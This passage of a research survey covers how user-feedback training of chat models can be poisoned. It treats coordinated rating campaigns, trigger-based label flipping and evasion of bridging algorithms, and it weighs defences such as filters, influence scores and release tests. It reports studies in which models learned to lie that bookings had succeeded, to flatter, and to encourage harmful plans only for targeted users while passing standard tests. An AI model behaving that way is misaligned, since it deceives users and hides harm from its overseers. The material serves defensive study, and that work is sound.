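Users may also exaggerate their preferences to get more of what they want. Under a strategyproof training method, no user could gain by exaggerating, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

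In a simplified version of one of their examples, one user cares only about brevity and another only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both users are honest and the developer adds up their preferences, A gets 1 and B gets 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first user pretends to dislike detail as much as the second user likes it, those two preferences cancel. A then gets 0.5 and B still gets 0.75, so the model learns to give B, and the first user's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

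A median removes the incentive to exaggerate when there is only one quality to decide. If three users want the values 0, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4. The third user gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median stays at 0.4. They could change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which would move it further from the 1 they want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to many qualities. Their algorithm estimates from each person's labels how much that person values each of $d$ features of an answer. It then takes the median of each value across people and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the uncertainty in the estimates. With $n$ labels per person, the most anyone can gain by misreporting is of the order

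$$\kappa \sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa$ is smaller if the labels cover the model's possible behaviour better. Four times as many labels per person halve the possible gain. For a user with ten ratings and a model with 100 features, the square root is about 3, which is no real limit if satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

Completely removing the incentive to misreport preferences can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an exactly strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% with ten labellers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

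The median method avoids this limit by tolerating a small incentive to misreport and by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Its shortfall in average satisfaction is then of the order

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where the second term also depends on how well the labels cover the best policy. The first term arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second grows with the number of people, so twice as many labellers need four times as many labels each to keep it constant.

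The guarantee covers one person who misreports alone, but not a coalition. Suppose three users value two features at (1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the model can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. Both medians are −0.1, so the model sets both features to −1, and each of the first two users gets a satisfaction of −0.9. If those two agree to report (1, 1), both medians become 1 and each gets +0.9, which neither could have achieved alone. The third user's satisfaction falls from 2 to −2.

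These results are theoretical, with no experiments on language models.

### Agreement between opposing groups

Bridging-based ranking replaces majority support with support from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Meta uses the same core algorithm. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe how it models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

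$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous the user is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place users and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm learns all these numbers from past ratings. It shows a note to the public only if $i_n$, the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, is above about 0.40.

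For a single note, this amounts to fitting a line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The height of the line at viewpoint 0 determines $i_n$. Suppose 90 raters at viewpoint +0.5 all call a note helpful and ten raters at −0.5 all call it unhelpful. The line runs from 0 to 1 and has a height of 0.5 in the middle. With $\mu = 0.17$ and raters of average generosity, $i_n$ is 0.33, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. A note that 70% of each group finds helpful has a flat line and an $i_n$ of 0.53, so it appears. (The real algorithm also has penalties that pull these numbers towards zero.)

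A campaign whose members all share one viewpoint therefore gains little from its size. But the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can build up histories that make them appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this on X's published data. For up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to push the note over the threshold. None of the notes that the algorithm had rated clearly unhelpful could be raised with so few. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost about $30 per note, using phone-verified accounts at $3 a month.

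The simulation covered the core algorithm without X's other safeguards, such as a check for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. In response to the attack, X added a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X had requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker who cannot choose which notes X asks about needs many more accounts, 100 times as many if X asks 1% of users about each note.

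Attackers can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 users, some of whom marked down every helpful note with a particular slant. When these attackers made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant, attackers could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of raters. Even without attackers, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes under favourable conditions.

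Both tests involve ranking notes, each rated by many people. A chat assistant usually generates a new answer for each user, so the developer would first have to group similar answers or show the same answer to many people. It is easier to request ratings from a random sample of users. This would also prevent a campaign from choosing the questions on which its ratings count, although campaign accounts could still be in the sample.

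### A fixed limit per voter

Bridging needs enough raters on both sides, and a median offers no protection if only one person scores an item. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by requiring that adding or removing one voter change any item's score by at most a fixed amount $L$. A group of $F$ malicious voters can then move a score by at most $F \cdot L$, even if nobody else has voted. The method was developed in collaboration with the Tournesol Association, whose platform lets volunteers judge online videos.

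One of their building blocks adds a pull towards zero to the definition of the median. If $\theta_n$ is the score from voter $n$, the result is

$$\arg\min_z \; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|.$$

Each voter pulls on $z$ equally hard, and the first term pulls $z$ back toward zero more strongly the further it moves away. These pulls balance when $z$ equals the number of voters above it minus the number below it, all multiplied by $L$. With $L = 0.001$, a single voter who gives a score of 100 moves $z$ only to 0.001.

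In the earlier example of a niche question, 40 honest users want a parameter to rise by 1 and 300 campaign accounts want it to fall by 1. With $L = 0.001$, the honest users alone would raise it by 0.04. The campaign changes the result to −0.26, a shift of $300 \times 0.001$, whereas an ordinary median would give −1. The protection also limits the honest users, who could achieve only 4% of the correction they wanted even with no campaign. Raising $L$ to 0.01 would let them achieve 40%, but the campaign could then bring the result down to −1.

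On popular items, the method can preserve minority views that a median would suppress. Its second building block limits scores to a range around the first block's result, and the range widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the second block returns the ordinary average once there are at least $8/L$ voters, which is 800 for $L = 0.01$ and 8,000 for $L = 0.001$. A large group of attackers can still shift that average, but each attacker can shift it by at most $L$.

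The full algorithm, Mehestan, also puts voters' scores on a common scale, because some people give extreme scores and others cautious ones. If all voters have the same underlying preferences, Mehestan recovers them once enough people have scored each item and every two voters have scored some of the same items, so their scales can be compared. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with a fixed limit on each voter's influence can always recover preferences that only a majority shares. Adding random noise in proportion to $L$ makes any method with such a limit differentially private.

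Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan with malicious voters who gave random scores, which is a much weaker attack than a campaign that pushes scores in one direction. Mehestan scores a list of items and does not train a language model. A developer could use those scores to decide which answers to reward, but only if several users had rated the same answers or the developer had grouped similar ones.

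## Filtering feedback and testing the retrained model

Aggregation rules limit how much each rating counts, regardless of the rated conversation's content. The developer of a chat assistant can also read the feedback, remove what looks false or coordinated, and test the retrained model before releasing it.

### Filters on the rated answer

The simplest semantic filter checks the answer a user approved. A safety classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text, can reject approvals of abusive answers. A fact check compares the claims in an answer with trusted sources. Another language model can also judge the answer by following written instructions about what counts as harmful or false. These filters treat a lone volunteer and 300 fake accounts alike, because they don't depend on who gave the rating.

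A judge can miss falsehoods outside its knowledge. Even before the attack by Hillel and colleagues, Zephyr was much worse at rejecting the invented financial news than the invented animal. A judge has to look up yesterday's share prices to recognise a false report about them.

The attacker also gives a thumbs down to true answers, which a fact check won't flag. The developer could treat every thumbs down on a true answer as suspicious, but honest users often dislike such answers for their length or tone.

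*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a judge protects a model that learns from ratings. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained over several rounds, using KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. None of the users was an attacker, but some rewarded harmful answers. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans and to lie that bookings had succeeded.

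The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and removed those it rated harmful. They tried basing the judgements on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as negative training examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often did not flag as harmful.

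In the therapy conversations, the judge recognised most harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline answers it let through. This may be because users consistently preferred the more encouraging of two acceptable answers, and training extended that preference to answers the judge would have rejected. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably catch more of the subtle cases but might still let borderline answers through.

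### Filters on the prompt

In the attack on Zephyr, the attacker's prompt already contained the false claim. A developer could therefore give less weight to a rating when the user supplied the answer. The developer could detect this by comparing the answer's probability with and without the supplied text. If the model makes a claim 50% of the time after the full prompt but only 0.01% of the time after the plain question, the user's text has made the claim 5,000 times as likely. The rating then provides little evidence about what the model would say unprompted. Nobody appears to have tested such a filter on a chat assistant's feedback.

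Looking for known phrases would be less reliable, because an attacker can vary the wording without weakening the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of contrived wordings worked at least as well as a single one. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem but also flags honest requests to translate, shorten or correct a text, because those answers repeat much of the prompt. The developer would need to recognise such tasks and treat their ratings as feedback on the editing.

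Prompts can also carry a trigger. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in a dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs to make models give harmful answers. Flipping 0.5% of the labels (about 212 pairs) was enough when they also added a trigger to those pairs' prompts, compared with as much as 25% without a trigger. They conclude that developers should check prompts for tampering when they collect preferences. Their attacker knew the dataset and could choose the most effective pairs, which a rater cannot do.

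A prompt filter does not help when the model makes the mistake an attacker wants without being told to. The attacker could ask ordinary programming questions and approve only the insecure answers. The filter is therefore most useful against invented facts, which are harder to plant.

### Filters on accounts

A rating that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious beside the account's other ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier on 200 examples, about ten from each user, to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls.

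The filters split the data into parts and train a classifier on all but one of them. The classifier predicts the labels in the remaining part, and the process repeats until every example has a predicted label. One filter removes each example whose label contradicts the prediction. Another rejects all of a user's data if too many of their labels contradict the predictions. A third combines the two, rejecting all data from the worst users and removing single examples from the rest.

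The table gives the final classifier's error rate in percent for two kinds of troll. With only helpers and no filter, it was 4%.

| Filter | Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls who send only unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 21 |
| Single examples | 19 | 31 |
| Whole users | 23 | 38 |
| Users and examples | 12 | 28 |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8 | 5 |

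The combined filter did best against trolls who reversed labels, because they repeatedly reveal themselves but also supply some correct labels. It caught 83% of the false labels, and 54% of what it removed was false. Since 40% of all labels were false, it must also have removed nearly half of the correct ones. The classifier still improved because the share of false labels in the remaining data fell to about 18%.

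All three filters made the results worse against the trolls in the last column. These trolls used unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and nobody else supplied correctly labelled examples of the same kind, so the filter's own classifier had nothing to learn the right labels from. A campaign on a subject that few honest users rate would cause the same problem.

Ju and colleagues also used messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had deployed. Annotators judged 31% of the messages in this dataset to be of poor quality. The researchers scored each message by combining its own trustworthiness, $f(x)$, with the average for the same user's other messages, $g$:

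$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a fairly innocent message with $f(x) = 0.6$ gets only 0.4 if the user's other messages average 0.2. The combined score identified poor messages better than scoring each one alone. But it would also protect a campaign member who gives five false ratings after years of honest ones.

Other filters look for accounts that act together, such as fifty accounts that rate answers to the same question within an hour, use nearly identical prompts or approve the same unusual claim. Each sign also has an innocent explanation. A news event can lead thousands of people to ask the same question at once, and students may paste the same homework problem into an assistant.

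*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated coordinated accounts in systems that recommend news, films and music. Each simulation had 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which the campaign promoted. Over 30 rounds, the system recommended ten items at a time to each honest user, and people's responses affected later recommendations. The researchers measured how often the system recommended the promoted items, with and without the campaign, in otherwise identical runs. Coordination raised these items' share of recommendations by 3 to 47 percentage points when the ranking used popularity or other feedback, but had almost no effect when recommendations were random.

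They then tested several ranking penalties. A penalty on items whose accounts acted in sync reduced the campaign's reach in all six combinations of dataset and feedback-based ranking. A penalty on items with similar content often failed to help and sometimes increased the campaign's share. The similarity penalty compares items with one another without checking whether they are true, so its failure is little evidence about whether fact-checking would work.

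The result for synchrony is probably too favourable. The simulated campaign concentrated its activity in short periods, and the penalty used an error-free measure of that behaviour. Real accounts can spread their ratings over weeks. Li and colleagues caution that fans, civic movements and people responding to an emergency also coordinate, and they recommend review or added friction rather than automatic removal. Their simulation had no chatbot, so it shows only that timing can be a useful signal when a campaign is careless about it.

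### Filters on estimated influence

A developer can also estimate what each rating would do to the model. An influence function gives the approximate change in a chosen test loss when one training example counts slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to reward models. For a preference pair $d_i$, the influence is

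$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i),$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted examples, $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on the pair, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Suppose there is one parameter, the trusted loss has gradient 0.2, the curvature is 0.5 and the pair's gradient is −0.3. The influence is then $-0.2 \times 2 \times (-0.3) = 0.12$. It is positive, so giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples.

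The full calculation is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximated the curvature and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This reduces storage for a million preference pairs from 160 terabytes to 256 gigabytes.

In one test, the researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs so that longer answers won. In another, they flipped 4.17% in favour of flattering answers. Influence scores identified these pairs better than GPT-4o and methods that look for outliers did. The researchers also applied the method to the original, unaltered dataset. Human annotators agreed that 47 of 100 flagged pairs had the wrong label, so about half the flags were false alarms.

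These results depended on trusted examples chosen for the suspected fault. The researchers assembled 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise to find the bias towards length, and used 171 pairs in which it was objective to find flattery. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) has the same requirement, because its method compares each training example with known unsafe outputs. Someone looking for ratings that promote a false claim about a company therefore has to know the claim first.

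Anomaly filters do not need a named target, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that they missed most flipped labels. They poisoned 5% of their dataset and looked for pairs with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or a high loss. When they clustered the gradients, the only clusters made up mainly of poisoned pairs contained one to five examples each. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss left most of the flipped pairs in the dataset. Removing those with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flips in one attack but failed against two others, and a developer wouldn't know which attack to expect.

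### Base rates

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If a million ratings include 1,000 from a campaign, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 2% of the honest ones would remove 950 campaign ratings and 19,980 honest ones.

| | Campaign ratings | Honest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed | 950 | 19,980 |
| Kept | 50 | 979,020 |

Fewer than 5% of the removed ratings are malicious. To raise that share to half, the filter could wrongly remove only about 0.1% of honest ratings. Meta's combined filter would do far worse here than in its original test, because if it again removed nearly half of the honest ratings, fewer than one in 500 of the ratings it removed would come from the campaign. A developer could set stricter thresholds for removing ratings, but would then catch less of the campaign.

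Losing 2% of honest ratings might hardly affect training if the filter's errors were random, but they may fall mainly on people with unusual opinions. A developer who suspended accounts based on such a filter would mostly punish innocent people.

A second filter can reduce false alarms if the developer removes only ratings that both filters flag. If the second has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the developer removes about 903 campaign ratings and 400 honest ones, so 69% of the removed ratings are malicious. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, when both filters react to the same unusual behaviour. For example, a topic filter and a timing filter may both flag ratings from a person who asks about an obscure medical condition every day.

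The result is very different within a narrow subject. In the earlier niche example, 300 campaign accounts and 40 honest users rate answers to one question. The same filter would leave 15 campaign ratings and about 39 honest ones, restoring the honest majority, and almost all the ratings it removed would come from the campaign. This holds only if the 2% error rate applies to those 40 people. They all give the same rating to the same kind of answer, which can look like coordination. If the filter removed 26 of them, the campaign would keep its majority, by 15 to 14.

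A campaign can also respond to filtering by sending more ratings. If 5% get through, sending 20,000 ratings puts 1,000 in the training data. This takes more effort, and the campaign is easier to notice if the extra ratings come from the same accounts. Caps on each account's ratings add to the effort.

### Harm from data that passes a filter

A model can still be unsafe even if a filter catches everything recognisably harmful in its training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues showed that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them.

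None of these findings comes from ratings, and an attacker who submits ratings has less freedom than one who writes training data. But the findings mean that a developer cannot judge whether a model is safe only by how its training data looks, and also has to examine the trained model.

### The GPT-4o release

After withdrawing the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025, OpenAI described how it had tested the model before release. Automated tests measured mathematics, programming, general usefulness and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

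The update generally did well in the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff said the model felt slightly off, but flattery was not on their list of things to look for, and no release test measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

One weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had introduced as a training signal. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and users in the test will then rate it more highly. The test measures how successfully the developer optimised for approval, but it cannot show that approval was a poor goal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

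OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. To reduce the harm quickly, the company that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the change in tone affected enough conversations that people noticed within days.

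The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before some releases. These volunteers may notice problems that staff miss, but members of a coordinated campaign could also volunteer.

### Standard tests and targeted harm

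The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful plans or lie about bookings, but often scored no worse on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training. A dedicated sycophancy test might therefore not have caught them. Adding safety examples was not very effective, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, the added examples improved the test scores without doing much to reduce the harmful behaviour, which would have given a developer false confidence.

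Harm became harder to detect when it affected fewer people. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on the public tests did not differ from the original model's. An ordinary test prompt lacks the personal details that trigger the harmful behaviour, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations might have them.

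Language models simulated all the users, and real people may reward harmful advice less consistently. The researchers also tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn hidden, targeted behaviour from honest ratings, without anyone planning an attack.

### Why tests miss narrow false claims

A false claim about one company affects far fewer conversations than flattery does. If it changes the answer to one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 10% chance of including an affected prompt. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. A general test score would also stay almost the same, as it did in the attack on Zephyr.

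A test of the retrained model reveals poisoning only if it includes an affected prompt and someone recognises that the answer is false. An automated judge may accept a plausible false headline among thousands of correct answers, for the same reason the filter accepted it before training.

Trying the model on a small group of users has similar limits. If that group sends a million prompts, about ten will concern the claim. Even if all ten users gave a thumbs down, approval across the million prompts would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points. Most would probably not complain, because they asked in order to learn the answer. If 500 million users each sent one prompt a week, the claim would come up about 5,000 times a week.

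Developers can choose better test questions by starting from the feedback. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to prompts like those in its training data, since a hidden behaviour may not appear on other prompts. Only the developer can do this, because outsiders do not have the prompts. For a feedback campaign, the developer could group ratings by subject, ask both the old and the new model a plain question about each subject, and check the answers that changed. In the niche example, the 340 ratings would lead the developer to include a question on that subject. If the models answered 10,000 questions and 3% of the answers changed, people or fact-checking systems would have to examine 300 changes.

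This comparison would still miss a behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger or on a particular kind of user. It could also miss a claim the old model had already learned from an earlier batch of ratings. To detect slow changes, the developer would also have to compare the new model with much older versions.

### Rolling back a model

Returning to an earlier version of the model removes whatever it has learned since, but leaves the campaign's ratings in the training data. If the developer trains on that data again, the claim may come back. Influence estimates are more useful at this stage than before release, because the developer now knows the claim. Trusted answers that contradict the claim can help the developer find the ratings that taught it to the model, even if the developer no longer knows which accounts they came from.

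Rollback is also harder when a campaign goes unnoticed for long. A developer that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does for its coding agent, would produce about 67 versions in two weeks. If the campaign went unnoticed for that long, restoring the version from before it would undo two weeks of useful training. The developer could instead train the current model on examples that contradict the claim. This worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to contradict.
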